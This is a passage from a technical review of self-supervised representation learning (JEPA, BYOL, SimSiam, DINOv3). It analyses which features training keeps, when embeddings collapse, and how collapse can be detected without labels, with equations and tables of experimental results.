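| Center and residual | Yes, and adds nonzero constants | Yes, through experiments | Supported by removing parts of the gradient |
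| Orthonormalization | Yes | Any encoder, but a linear predictor | Yields good predictors, but assumes the embeddings still vary |
| Rank difference | Yes | Yes, if the predictor acts on each direction separately | Predicts several failures, but not DirectPred's without an EMA target |
| Substitution and acceleration | Yes | Yes, by proof for a small network | Proved for artificial data |
| Scaling to length one | Yes, as a change to the loss | Proof covers a linear encoder | Refuted as a general requirement; may help under strong weight decay |
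| Curved projection head | Yes, near collapse | Yes, for smooth heads | Refuted at exact collapse, supported near it |

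## Which features does the training keep?

An encoder can avoid a constant output and still discard what matters in an image. In linear models, training keeps a feature if its value in one view is a good predictor of its value in the other. Such features are often useful, but experiments with video show that they can also be worthless.

### Weight decay as a filter

Tian and colleagues' linear model gave every direction of the data the same noise, so directions differed only in their starting values. Wang and colleagues dropped this assumption in analyzing DirectSet, the family of computed predictors that includes DirectCopy. In their model, two views of an image agree exactly along some directions, called invariant directions. Along the others, called nuisance directions, each view adds its own noise of variance $v$ to a signal of variance 1. The encoder starts with the same weight $\delta$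 in every direction.

Let $w$ be the encoder's weight along one direction, $\lambda$ the weight decay and $\alpha$ DirectSet's exponent. The predictor's eigenvalue is $p = w^{2\alpha}$, and training follows

$$\dot w = w\left[p\left(1-(1+v)p\right) - \lambda\right]$$

As in Tian and colleagues' model, a weight decay above $1/(4(1+v))$ shrinks a feature to zero from any start. Wang and colleagues turn this into a limit on the noise. For a given weight decay, training discards every feature with

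$$v > \frac{1}{4\lambda} - 1$$

The theorem requires a weight decay $\lambda$ between $1/(4(1+v))$ and $1/4$, and a starting weight with $\delta^{2\alpha} > (1-\sqrt{1-4\lambda})/2$. The encoder then converges to a multiple of the projection onto the invariant directions, so it keeps all of those directions at equal strength and removes the rest.

The same equation applies to two features that are both somewhat noisy. Suppose the alterations change an object's shape a little ($v = 0.25$) and its color a lot ($v = 2$), and both features start at $p = 0.5$:

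| Weight decay | Noise threshold | Final $p$ for shape | Final $p$ for color |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.746 | 0.272 |
| 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.683 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle setting separates the two features. With less decay the encoder keeps both, and with more it loses both.

Wang and colleagues also prove that this filtering can reduce the number of labeled examples needed. If the labels depend only on $r$ invariant directions, a linear model trained on the embeddings needs a number of labeled examples proportional to $r$ rather than to the number of input dimensions. The result does not cover labels that depend on discarded features. For example, an encoder that discards color does not help distinguish two birds that differ only in plumage color. Researchers determine which features are discarded when they choose the alterations, often without a particular task in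 mind.

Experiments with DirectCopy fit the theory loosely. On STL-10, accuracy after 300 epochs was 78.53% without weight decay, 82.01% with a decay of 0.0004 and 58.53% with 0.01. On CIFAR-10, accuracy also rose and then fell as decay increased, and stronger decay left fewer large eigenvalues in the correlation matrix of the embeddings. But Wang and colleagues did not check whether the lost directions were the ones that changed most between views. Removing weight decay, which makes the threshold infinite, lowered accuracy by less than four points on either dataset, so most of the accuracy must come from something other than this filter.

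### Covariance and influence

A second theory does not assume weight decay. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) compares embedding prediction with reconstruction, in which a network predicts the other view itself rather than its embedding. The standard reconstruction method is the masked autoencoder, which fills in missing parts of its input.

For a feature with value $x$ in one view and $y$ in the other, both with mean zero, let

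$$m = \mathbb{E}[x^2], \qquad g = \mathbb{E}[xy], \qquad \rho = \frac{g}{m}$$

The covariance $g$ measures how strongly the two values vary together. The regression coefficient $\rho$ measures how well $x$ predicts $y$, since the best linear prediction of $y$ is $\rho x$. Littwin and colleagues call features with a large $\rho$ *influential*. If the two views share a signal of variance 1 and have independent noise of variance $v$, then $g = 1$ at any noise level, but $\rho = 1/(1+v)$.

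The encoder is a chain of $L$ linear layers. Along one feature, each layer multiplies its input by $a$, so the encoder multiplies it by $w = a^L$. A last layer, the predictor or decoder, multiplies by $p$. It starts at $p = a$, and equal gradients keep the two equal. The losses are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\left[(pwx - \mathrm{sg}(w)y)^2\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\left[(pwx - y)^2\right]$$

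for embedding prediction and reconstruction. Multiplying each error by $x$ and averaging gives the learning signals $w(g - pm)$ and $g - pwm$. After the chain rule, the substitution $p = w^{1/L}$ and the removal of a common factor $L$, the encoder's weight follows

$$\dot w = g\,w^{3-1/L} - m\,w^3 \quad\text{or}\quad \dot w = g\,w^{2-1/L} - m\,w^3$$

The growth term in the first equation, for embedding prediction, has an extra factor of $w$ because the target is itself an embedding and starts out small. Setting each rate to zero gives final weights of $\rho^L$ for embedding prediction and $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$ for reconstruction.

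Take two features with the same covariance, $g = 1$, and noise variances of 0.25 and 1. Their regression coefficients are 0.8 and 0.5, and their final weights depend on depth:

| Encoder layers | Embedding prediction: clean, noisy | Ratio | Reconstruction: clean, noisy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.89, 0.71 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.64, 0.25 | 2.6 | 0.86, 0.63 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.33, 0.03 | 10.5 | 0.83, 0.56 | 1.5 |

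With five layers, embedding prediction nearly erases the noisy feature, while reconstruction retains it at about two thirds the strength of the clean one.

Noise also affects how soon the encoder learns a feature. Under embedding prediction, the second term of the equation reduces early growth by a fraction $w^{1/L}/\rho$. For a starting weight of 0.0001 and five layers, that is 20% for the clean feature and 32% for the noisy one. Under reconstruction, the fraction is $w^{1+1/L}/\rho$, or only a few thousandths of a percent. As a result, the noisy feature takes about 21% longer than the clean one to reach a fixed share of its final weight under embedding prediction, according to Littwin and colleagues' formula. Under reconstruction, the two times differ by less than 1%.

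The two methods can therefore learn features in opposite orders. Suppose the noisy feature has 10% more covariance and the same $\rho$. Reconstruction now learns it about 9% sooner than the clean feature, but embedding prediction still learns it about 10% later. If training stops early, the two methods can end up with different features. The orders differ only if the encoder is deep and its starting weights are not too small. As the starting weights approach zero, $w^{1/L}$ does too, and covariance sets the order for both methods.

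These results rest on several assumptions:

- The matrices of variances and covariances are diagonal, so each feature in one view predicts only itself in the other.
- Every layer starts as a small multiple of an orthogonal matrix, in an arrangement that lines the network up with the features.
- The network is linear and learns in very small steps.

Littwin and colleagues saw the same ordering in linear networks with ordinary random starting weights and random batches. They expect real data to depart significantly from the diagonal assumption. They leave nonlinear networks to later work. *CaMBRAIN* (2026) uses their analysis to motivate its training on noisy recordings of brain activity, but calls the analysis "not a theorem about our specific encoder".

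Noisy data do not always favor embedding prediction in practice. *Stochastic Optimal Control for Continuous-Time fMRI Representation Learning* (2025) compares embedding prediction with reconstruction on brain scans, using the prediction of a person's age as the test. The squared error was 0.719 with embedding prediction alone and 0.480 with reconstruction alone. Adding a little embedding prediction to reconstruction lowered the error to 0.466, a gain no larger than the variation between runs.

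### Predictable but useless features

A background that never changes has the largest possible influence, $\rho = 1$, however deep the encoder is. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when such a background contains no useful information. They generated sequences of 17 images in which a dot moves across a square, and trained networks to predict the embedding of the next image from the current embedding and the dot's movement. They then trained a linear probe to recover the dot's position from the embeddings.

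Some sequences had random noise or photographs behind the dot. Embedding prediction ignored the background and located the dot well when the background changed at every step. It failed when the background stayed fixed within a sequence but differed between sequences, even after Sobal and colleagues tuned the settings for each noise level. Reconstruction still worked unless the background was very bright.

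These networks had safeguards in the loss. One version penalized embeddings with too little variance or with correlated components, and another used negative pairs. A short calculation shows why the first safeguard does not help. Let the encoder copy $D$ independent noise values from the background into its $D$ outputs, and let the predictor return its input unchanged:

- The background is the same in the next image, so the prediction error is zero.
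- Backgrounds differ between sequences, so every output varies and the variance penalty is zero.
- The noise values are independent, so the correlation penalty is zero.

The embeddings fill every available direction, yet they contain nothing about the dot.

*H-JEPA* (2026), which presents a system for planning from images, objects that this example proves only that a useless encoder can reach zero loss, "not that the objective *prefers* it". The example also assumes Gaussian noise and a predictor that copies its input. *H-JEPA* extends the argument beyond these assumptions and adds a loss term for inferring the action from consecutive embeddings. Sobal and colleagues had found that a model trained only to infer the action located the dot under every kind of background. But such a model captures only what the action controls, and it failed when the images contained other dots worth tracking.

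Color can play the part of the fixed background in still photographs. Two crops of one photograph usually contain similar proportions of each color, and these proportions differ between photographs. Unless the alterations distort color, a network can match crops by color alone. Grill and colleagues trained BYOL and the contrastive method SimCLR on ImageNet with fewer alterations:

| Alterations | BYOL (%) | SimCLR (%) |
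|---|---|---|
| Full set | 72.5 | 67.9 |
| Without color distortion | 63.4 | 45.7 |
| Random crops only | 59.4 | 40.3 |

Grill and colleagues argue that SimCLR only has to tell photographs apart, so its loss gives little reward for encoding more once color is enough. BYOL has to predict whatever the target embedding contains. If the target also captures shape, the online network lowers its error by keeping shape too. This would explain how BYOL retains a feature once the target has it, but not how the target came to have it. They also did not measure whether BYOL's embeddings held more information besides color.

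Contrastive training on recordings has a similar weakness. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) finds that two contrastive architectures encode noise that persists throughout a recording. The remedy is to take negative pairs from the same recording, because the noise is then identical in positive and negative pairs and cannot help to tell them apart.

### Features that predict each other

*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) collects further examples from JEPAs whose losses include safeguards against collapse. Karmann and colleagues found that a network trained on the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. The Enigma Team found that even a small pattern took up most of the embedding when it stayed fixed within each sequence. When Pendharkar placed a randomly changing cue in front of a predictable background, the cue could barely be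 recovered from the embeddings, even though it determined which action earned a reward.

Levy and colleagues object to the common reading that training judges each feature by its own predictability. They prove that if the safeguard fixes how much information the embedding can hold, an ideally trained encoder selects the *set* of features $S$ that maximizes

$$I\left(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\right)$$

where $Y_t(S)$ stands for the values of those features at time $t$, and $I$ is mutual information. An unpredictable feature can belong to the best set if it helps to predict other members.

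Suppose a traffic light turns red or green at random at each step, and a cyclist rides at the next step if the light is green now. Neither the light's color nor the cyclist's movement carries any information about its own next value. Together they carry one bit about their future, because the light's present color determines whether the cyclist rides next. A background with two bits of unchanging detail takes up the same space but carries two bits about its own future, so the encoder would still keep the background over the pair if it had room for only one.

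In experiments with artificial image sequences and embeddings too small to hold every feature, an unpredictable feature became easier to recover as it became more useful for predicting other features. Strengthening the links within one group of features could also push out a competing group that had not changed. These results qualify Littwin and colleagues' ranking, which assumes diagonal covariances and so excludes links between features. However, the proof concerns the minimum of a loss with a safeguard, and BYOL and SimSiam do not train toward the minimum of their own losses.

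### When several answers are correct

In text, the surrounding words often leave several possibilities open. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, argue that this makes embedding prediction a poor fit for language. As with BYOL's optimal predictor, the best prediction under squared error is the average target embedding for the given context, and the target's variance around that average remains as error. If a medical test is equally likely to be "positive" or "negative", and the two words have embeddings $u$ and $-u$, the best prediction is zero, which represents neither word and leaves an error of $\|u\|^2$. An encoder could remove this error by giving both words the same embedding, but the embedding would then no longer show the test result. A conventional language model avoids this problem by assigning a probability to each word.

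Dinh and Vo built a text version of I-JEPA, which they call T-JEPA, with a predictor, a stop-gradient and an EMA target. They trained it on three million English sentences, alongside BERT, a standard model that predicts missing words, and several other methods. They then froze each encoder and tested it on judging film reviews, where chance is 50%, and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where chance is about 33%:

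| Method | Film reviews (%) | Sentence pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.91 | 59.72 |
| VICReg, hidden words | 63.12 | 43.93 |
| BYOL, replaced words | 61.77 | 43.99 |
| BYOL, hidden words | 50.23 | 34.28 |
| T-JEPA | 50.02 | 33.34 |

BYOL learned something when one view was the full sentence and the other had some words replaced. Its performance fell to about chance when both views had words missing, which supports the argument about ambiguity.

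The evidence on *why* T-JEPA collapsed is weaker. In a separate diagnostic run, the estimated information shared by context and target leveled off early and collapse came later, and Dinh and Vo conclude that poor predictability leads to collapse. But in five repeat runs, the embeddings were nearly parallel for most of training, with only a brief spread in the middle, so the order of events is unclear. Dinh and Vo also prove that an encoder can reach zero loss by sorting texts into a few classes, but this doesn't establish the cause, because the stop-gradient keeps training from directly merging the targets to reduce the error.

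T-JEPA failed both the collapse tests and the transfer tests. Dinh and Vo's further claim is that a network could pass the first and still fail the second. They consider SIGReg, the anti-collapse term in *LeJEPA*, which pushes the overall distribution of embeddings toward a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The covariance of the target embeddings has two sources:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z') = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(z' \mid \text{context})\right] + \mathrm{Cov}\left(\mathbb{E}[z' \mid \text{context}]\right)$$

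The variance in each direction is the sum of a part that the context does not predict and a part that it does. SIGReg constrains only the sum. If every direction has variance 1, the predictable part could be 0.99 or 0.01, and a test of overall spread would give the same result.

Dinh and Vo prove that embeddings can satisfy SIGReg while the information they share with their context approaches zero. The proof does not show that training ends at such a point, where the prediction loss would be high. The unpredictable part of an embedding could also be useful, since it could identify the missing word. Dinh and Vo predict, but have not tested, that T-JEPA with SIGReg would keep its embeddings spread out and still transfer much worse than BERT. The closest evidence is the result for VICReg, which has its own anti-collapse term and scored above chance but far below BERT. However, VICReg compares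 two corrupted copies of a sentence and does not predict the embeddings of missing words.

Embedding prediction can still help language models when another loss preserves the distinctions between words. Dinh and Vo cite LLM-JEPA, in which Huang and colleagues trained a model to translate descriptions into search patterns using both embedding prediction and ordinary next-word prediction. Accuracy was 57.29% with next-word prediction alone, 70.42% with both losses and zero with embedding prediction alone.

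## When do these methods collapse after all?

Dinh and Vo's text model collapsed even with a predictor, a stop-gradient and an EMA target. They point out that an EMA target puts no lower limit on how much its outputs vary. Networks trained on images or tables can also fail with every component in place. Most of these failures are partial, and some reports of collapse describe little more than lower accuracy.

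### Small networks on large datasets

Li, Efros and Pathak (2022), in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, trained SimSiam on ImageNet with encoders of different sizes, each for 500,000 steps:

| Encoder | Length of its output | Weights (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 11.7 | 30.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 512 | 21.8 | 16.8 |
| 50 layers, narrow | 512 | 31.9 | 17.5 |
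| 26 layers, wide | 2,048 | 16.0 | 61.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 25.6 | 68.1 |

Wide networks did far better than narrow ones, even when the wide ones had fewer weights, and extra depth made narrow networks worse. Li and colleagues suggest that a network can lose more information at each narrow layer.

They then trained ResNet-18 on between 1% and 100% of ImageNet, again for the same number of steps. With 1% of the images, the embeddings varied in every direction. With 5% or more, they showed partial dimensional collapse. About 80 of the 512 directions lost nearly all their variance, and the variance in the weakest 300 or so shrank further as the dataset grew. Accuracy, measured by giving each image the label of its most similar training images, was highest at 5%, where the collapse had already begun, so a little collapse did less harm than training on too few images.

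The small networks had the capacity to learn better features. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to reproduce the outputs of a ResNet-50 trained with SimSiam, it reached 58.9% accuracy, almost twice what it reached when trained with SimSiam directly. A ResNet-18 trained with BYOL reached 47.6%, and its features did not collapse onto fewer directions. So the problem lies in SimSiam's training, and BYOL's EMA target probably prevents it. These SimSiam runs used the settings that work for ResNet-50, so retuning might also help.

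Their remedy changes only the order of the images. They split ImageNet into 100 chunks, trained on one chunk for 5,000 steps, discarded it and moved on to the next. Each image still appears about 100 times, but all within those 5,000 steps. In a hybrid version, they switched to ordinary epochs after 40 chunks.

| Order of the images | ResNet-18 (%) | ResNet-34 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
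| Ordinary epochs | 30.0 | 16.8 | 68.1 |
| Chunks added to a growing pool | 33.0 | 22.2 | 67.7 |
| One chunk at a time | 44.5 | 45.0 | 55.9 |
| One chunk at a time, then ordinary epochs | 48.3 | 50.3 | 67.6 |

Training one chunk at a time prevented the collapse in both small networks. But it hurt ResNet-50, which hadn't collapsed without it and now forgot earlier chunks. In the hybrid runs, ResNet-18 began to collapse right after the switch but recovered, which suggests the first phase had given it a better starting point. Li and colleagues leave open why the order matters so much. The linear equations don't explain this, because they make no prediction about network or dataset size.

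### Local features that decay in long training

DINOv3's encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and produces an embedding for each patch and one for the whole image. Siméoni and colleagues trained a version with seven billion weights for a million steps. Classification from the whole-image embedding improved throughout. Segmentation, which uses the patch embeddings to label the object at each point, got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level.

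After 200,000 training steps, a patch's embedding was similar mainly to those of related patches. By 600,000 steps, it was also similar to those of many unrelated patches, and patch embeddings had moved closer to the embedding of the whole image. Siméoni and colleagues attribute this to an unstable balance in the loss, where the whole-image part comes to dominate the patch part.

Their fix, *Gram anchoring*, compares the current network with an earlier checkpoint of itself. Let $X_S$ and $X_G$ hold the current and earlier patch embeddings of one image, each scaled to length one, with one row per patch. The added loss is

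$$L_{\mathrm{Gram}} = \left\|X_SX_S^\top - X_GX_G^\top\right\|^2$$

Each entry of $XX^\top$ is the cosine similarity between two patches, so the loss preserves the pattern of similarities but lets the embeddings change, for example by rotating together. Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after a million steps, and performance on tasks that use patches improved within another 10,000. Using a checkpoint from 100,000 or 200,000 steps as the reference worked about equally well, while using one from a million steps gave worse results.

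This decay shrank the differences between patches *within* a photograph, so it does not count as collapse in the sense used so far. Embeddings of different photographs stayed distinct, since classification kept improving, and Siméoni and colleagues did not report directions with zero variance. The decay happened even though DINOv3's loss includes a term that spreads embeddings apart. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested the fix, Gram anchoring, with a different reference network. The fix greatly improved the matching of corresponding patches across views in a medium-sized transformer, but did not do so consistently in a larger one.

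### Does I-JEPA's EMA target fail?

I-JEPA, introduced in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), relies on differences between its two encoders to avoid collapse. In *Connecting Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture with Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Mo and Tong (2024) write that the EMA target does not adequately prevent "entire collapse". They added the three terms of VICReg, which reward variance, penalize correlation and pull matching embeddings together.

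| Version, ImageNet | After 100 epochs (%) | After 600 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 63.7 | 72.9 |
| With variance and correlation terms | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| With the matching term only | 67.6 | 73.2 |
| With all three | 69.5 | 73.7 |

An entirely collapsed encoder would score 0.1%, so Mo and Tong's baseline did not collapse. The matching term gave most of the early gain even when used alone, although a constant output would satisfy it perfectly. The table therefore shows faster learning but no evidence that the added terms kept the network from collapsing. Mo and Tong also apply Halvagal and colleagues' equation to I-JEPA with a linear predictor. In that equation, each direction's variance moves toward a fixed value as long as the stop-gradient is there, which is evidence against Mo and Tong's claim.

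*T-JEPA* (2024), a method for tabular data that shares its name with Dinh and Vo's text model, provides better evidence of collapse. Its network collapses at the start of training and normally recovers. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they retrained I-JEPA on ImageNet with its official code. On Jannis, a standard tabular dataset, the T-JEPA network recovered only if they appended an extra learned token to each sample's representation. *Drive vs. Decay* tries to determine whether an encoder escapes from near zero.

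### Drive and decay near zero

The theory uses a linear encoder, a linear predictor and an EMA target. The encoder receives a masked input $x_1$, while the target network receives the full input $x$. A second mask keeps a share $\kappa$ of the target's output features.

Along a single direction, every matrix becomes a number. Let $w$, $\bar w$ and $p$ be the weights of the encoder, target and predictor, and let $m = \mathbb{E}[x_1^2]$ and $g = \mathbb{E}[xx_1]$. Differentiating half the squared error, with a stop-gradient on the target, gives

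$$\dot w = -mp^2w + \kappa gp\,\bar w, \qquad \dot{\bar w} = \beta(w - \bar w), \qquad \dot p = \alpha_p\left(-mpw^2 + \kappa gw\bar w\right)$$

Linearizing around zero keeps only the terms with a single factor of $w$ or $\bar w$, since products of two small numbers are negligible. Every term in the predictor's equation is such a product, so near collapse the predictor barely changes while the encoder grows or shrinks, which justifies holding $p$ fixed.

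The remaining two equations contain two forces:

$$\text{decay: } \sigma = mp^2, \qquad \text{drive: } \gamma = \kappa gp$$

The decay comes from the prediction's own size, and the drive comes from the target's pull. If $w$ and $\bar w$ both change in proportion to $e^{\omega t}$, the growth rate $\omega$ must satisfy

$$\omega^2 + (\beta + \sigma)\omega + \beta(\sigma - \gamma) = 0$$

The two solutions multiply to $\beta(\sigma-\gamma)$. If the drive exceeds the decay, this product is negative, so one solution is positive and the direction grows. If the decay is larger, both solutions have negative real parts and the direction shrinks. The boundary is where the ratio of the two forces equals 1:

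$$\mu = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma} = \frac{g}{m}\cdot\frac{\kappa}{p}$$

The first factor depends only on the data and the input mask, and the second only on the predictor and the output mask. A predictor that starts ten times smaller raises the ratio tenfold.

The EMA speed $\beta$ does not appear in the ratio. For a noise variance of 0.25, $p = 0.5$ and no output mask, the ratio is 1.6, and the direction grows whether the target copies the encoder instantly (at a rate of 0.19) or follows it with $\beta = 0.01$ (at a rate of 0.006). In Tian and colleagues' equations, a lagging target could itself cause collapse because the target-to-encoder ratio could be held at a low value. Here the target-to-encoder ratio adjusts, because if the encoder shrinks, the slower target soon becomes larger than the encoder and pulls it back up.

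Masking affects directions differently. Suppose every input feature has variance 1 and survives the mask with probability $\theta$. For a direction along which the full input has variance $s$, the data factor is

$$\frac{g}{m} = \frac{s}{1-\theta+\theta s}$$

Raising $\theta$ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers this factor from 2.5 to 1.2 for a strong direction with $s = 4$, but raises it from 0.29 to 0.63 for a weak one with $s = 0.25$. Lighter masking therefore helps the weak directions, which are the ones at risk of collapse.

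With many directions, every data factor is multiplied by every predictor factor. For example, data factors of 0.8 and 0.4 and predictor factors of 2 and 1.5 give four products. Two of them, 1.6 and 1.2, exceed 1, but both use the same data direction, so only one independent direction can grow. *Drive vs. Decay* uses this count to set an upper limit on the rank of the growing part of the encoder. The limit requires the two data matrices to share eigenvectors with each other, and the two matrices that involve the predictor to do the same.

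### Why a ratio above 1 is not enough

In the one-number version of SimSiam, $m = 1+v$ and $g = 1$, and there is no output mask. With $p$ fixed and a weight decay of $\lambda$, the encoder grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot w}{w} = p\left(1-(1+v)p\right) - \lambda$$

Without weight decay, this is positive when $p < 1/(1+v)$, or equivalently when $\mu > 1$. The earlier example that collapsed is consistent with this, since it ended at $p = 0.87$ with a noise variance of 1, where $\mu = 0.57$.

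Weight decay adds to the forces that shrink the encoder, so the condition becomes $\mu > 1 + \lambda/\sigma$, as *Drive vs. Decay* also derives. With $v = 0.25$ and a weight decay of 0.1:

| Predictor $p$ | Ratio $\mu$ | Ratio needed | Net growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16.0 | 33.0 | −0.053 |
| 0.15 | 5.3 | 4.6 | +0.022 |
| 0.50 | 1.6 | 1.3 | +0.088 |
| 0.70 | 1.14 | 1.16 | −0.013 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.10 | −0.213 |

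The smallest predictor has by far the highest ratio, yet its encoder shrinks because both forces are much smaller than the weight decay. A ratio above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the encoder to grow, and starting with a small predictor helps only if it is not too small. The signs match the range for growth given earlier, from 0.117 to 0.683.

Arbel and colleagues' proof that zero is stable only appears to conflict with the drive-decay calculation. The calculation describes a small encoder paired with a predictor of ordinary size, but weight decay shrinks the predictor too, and a state in which both are near zero is stable.

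### Tests on tables and images

The main experiment used linear encoders on three tabular datasets. It combined nine starting scales for the predictor, from 0.0001 to 10, with ten masking levels and three random seeds. Of the 810 runs, 804 finished. With light masking, as the predictor's starting scale went from small to large, average effective rank at the end of training fell from 16.3 to 5.9, and accuracy, rescaled within each dataset, fell from 0.87 to 0.59.

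The limit on rank, computed from a version of the ratio that ignores signs, followed the effective rank closely on two datasets, with rank correlations of 0.91. On Jannis the correlation was 0.62, probably because several of the dataset's strongest directions have nearly equal variance and mix easily. *Drive vs. Decay* is ambiguous about whether the limit was computed from the initial or the final weights, and it would be a forecast only if computed from the initial ones. The weight decay was only 0.00001, so the sweep hardly tested the lower end of the table above.

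A median ratio above 1 did not guarantee success. With heavy masking and small predictors, the median ratio started at 2.5, but effective rank still fell from 11.1 to 4.6. The theory allows this because it only sets an upper limit on rank, and the fastest-growing direction can outgrow the rest. The threshold was even less reliable for the transformer version of T-JEPA, whose effective rank fell from 7.1 to 4.2 in settings the researchers classed as safe.

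They also designed a transformer predictor, *ResidualPred*, that starts close to the identity. A transformer normally mixes information from all the patches it receives. ResidualPred adds a large bias so that, at first, each visible patch attends almost only to itself. In I-JEPA training, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, and by 5.6 points on 100 ImageNet categories. Short runs of 30 epochs on all of ImageNet also compared it with the anti-collapse term SIGReg:

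| Version | Accuracy (%) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 25.2 | 107 |
| With SIGReg | 29.2 | 186 |
| With ResidualPred | 31.7 | 189 |
| With both | 32.2 | 207 |

Standard I-JEPA had not collapsed here, so ResidualPred improved a method that already worked. Its advantage shrank when the researchers trained three times as long, and they did not test the full official recipe.

SimSiam collapses when its predictor is the identity. ResidualPred starts near the identity but keeps learning. Freezing it at its starting weights caused the embeddings to collapse and eliminated the whole gain. The theory is only loosely linked to these results. The estimated drive did not distinguish the two predictors at initialization, but after a few steps that trained only the predictor, it was higher with ResidualPred in all nine comparisons.

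### How fragile are current recipes?

On natural images, methods with an EMA target are fairly robust. BYOL tolerated wide ranges of batch size and decay rate, losing at most a few points of accuracy, which is a reason to tune the settings but not a sign of collapse. SimSiam is more fragile. Its representations collapsed along dozens of directions when a smaller network replaced ResNet-50. The risk is greatest when a recipe is moved to text or tabular data, where even an EMA target has failed to prevent collapse.

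New kinds of data don't always cause collapse. Guetschel, El Ouahidi and colleagues (2026), in *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?*, trained JEPAs on recordings of electrical brain activity with 29 mask shapes, an EMA target and no anti-collapse term. Nine shapes were statistically tied for the best result. Masks that covered single channels, all channels or long stretches of time did poorly. Most of them also hurt masked autoencoders, whose target, the recording itself, cannot become constant, so those failures came from a badly chosen prediction task. Guetschel and colleagues did find one failure specific to JEPAs, called "bias-inflation collapse", that standard collapse detectors miss.

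Low rank can also have a cause other than training. In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026), the effective rank of the pooled graph embeddings was already low before the first epoch and stayed at the same value throughout training.

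## How can collapse be detected without labels?

Linear evaluation exposes a collapsed encoder, but it needs labels, and people often turn to self-supervised learning because they have none. The training loss needs no labels, but it is ambiguous. A constant output gives SimSiam its lowest possible loss, −1, so a quickly falling loss can mean that the network is learning well or that it is collapsing. A rising loss is ambiguous too, because in the one-number model the run that kept its signal ended with a higher loss than it started with. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) points out that a network that predicts embeddings also produces no pictures for a person to check, unlike one that reconstructs images. Researchers therefore measure the embeddings themselves.

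### The spread of each number

The simplest check is the standard deviation that Chen and He used to confirm SimSiam's collapse. Let $s_j$ be the standard deviation of the $j$-th number across images, $o$ the average embedding and $d$ how many numbers each embedding contains. With embeddings scaled to length one,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j^2 = 1 - \|o\|^2$$

Let $s_j$ be the standard deviation, across a batch, of coordinate $j$ of the $d$-dimensional embeddings after each is scaled to unit length. The sum of the squares $s_j^2$ is 1 when the embeddings are evenly scattered, with each $s_j$ equal to $1/\sqrt{d}$, and falls to zero at complete collapse. The check takes almost no compute, so it can run on every batch.

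It can miss dimensional collapse. The earlier example, with half the embeddings at (1, 1, 1) and half at (−1, −1, −1), would get a perfect score even though all the embeddings lie on one line. Chen and He also tracked the accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier during training, which would reveal this collapse but requires labels.

### Effective rank and RankMe

To count directions, put the embeddings of $n$ images into a matrix with one row per image and compute its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how strongly the embeddings extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The ordinary rank counts the singular values that are not zero. That is too crude here, because rounding errors alone can make a dead direction look alive. The effective rank uses their relative sizes instead:

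$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_k \sigma_k}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Four normalized singular values of 0.25 give an effective rank of 4. Values of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.18, although the ordinary rank is still 4. *Drive vs. Decay* uses this formula for its effective ranks, and Garrido and colleagues use the same quantity, which they call *RankMe*, to judge a trained network.

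Effective rank ignores scale, so the result depends on whether one first subtracts the average embedding. If a network outputs a constant plus tiny random noise, subtracting the average leaves only the noise, and the effective rank can be close to $d$ even though the network has almost completely collapsed. RankMe does not subtract the average, so the constant appears as one huge singular value and brings the result closer to 1. But a shared offset also lowers the result when it does no harm to a classifier. It is safer to report the standard deviation alongside the rank.

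Garrido and colleagues expected rank to matter because a linear classifier can barely increase it. The classifier multiplies the embeddings by a matrix, which cannot raise their rank, and adds a constant, which can raise it by at most one. Embeddings that span too few directions therefore limit how well any linear classifier can fit the labels. This limit stops mattering once the rank exceeds the number of classes, and a high rank does not guarantee that the directions are useful.

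The RankMe paper tested its measure on 110 networks trained with five methods, including SimCLR, VICReg and DINO. For each of nine training settings, such as VICReg's learning rate, it picked the value that gave the highest effective rank and compared the resulting accuracy with that of the best value chosen using ImageNet labels. When rank was measured on the projector's outputs, RankMe's choices were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the best ones, and 1.3 points at worst. Higher rank did not always mean higher accuracy. For example, some networks of full rank performed poorly, and on a dataset of car models the best VICReg network did not have the highest rank.

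### The slope of the spectrum

RankMe reduces the spectrum to a count, while *α-ReQ*, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures how steeply it falls. The method sorts the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix from largest to smallest and fits a power law:

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

A small $\alpha$ means the embeddings use many directions almost equally. With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with $\alpha = 3$ it has a thousandth. According to *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026), Agrawal and colleagues argued that quality is highest near $\alpha = 1$, so a flatter spectrum is not always better.

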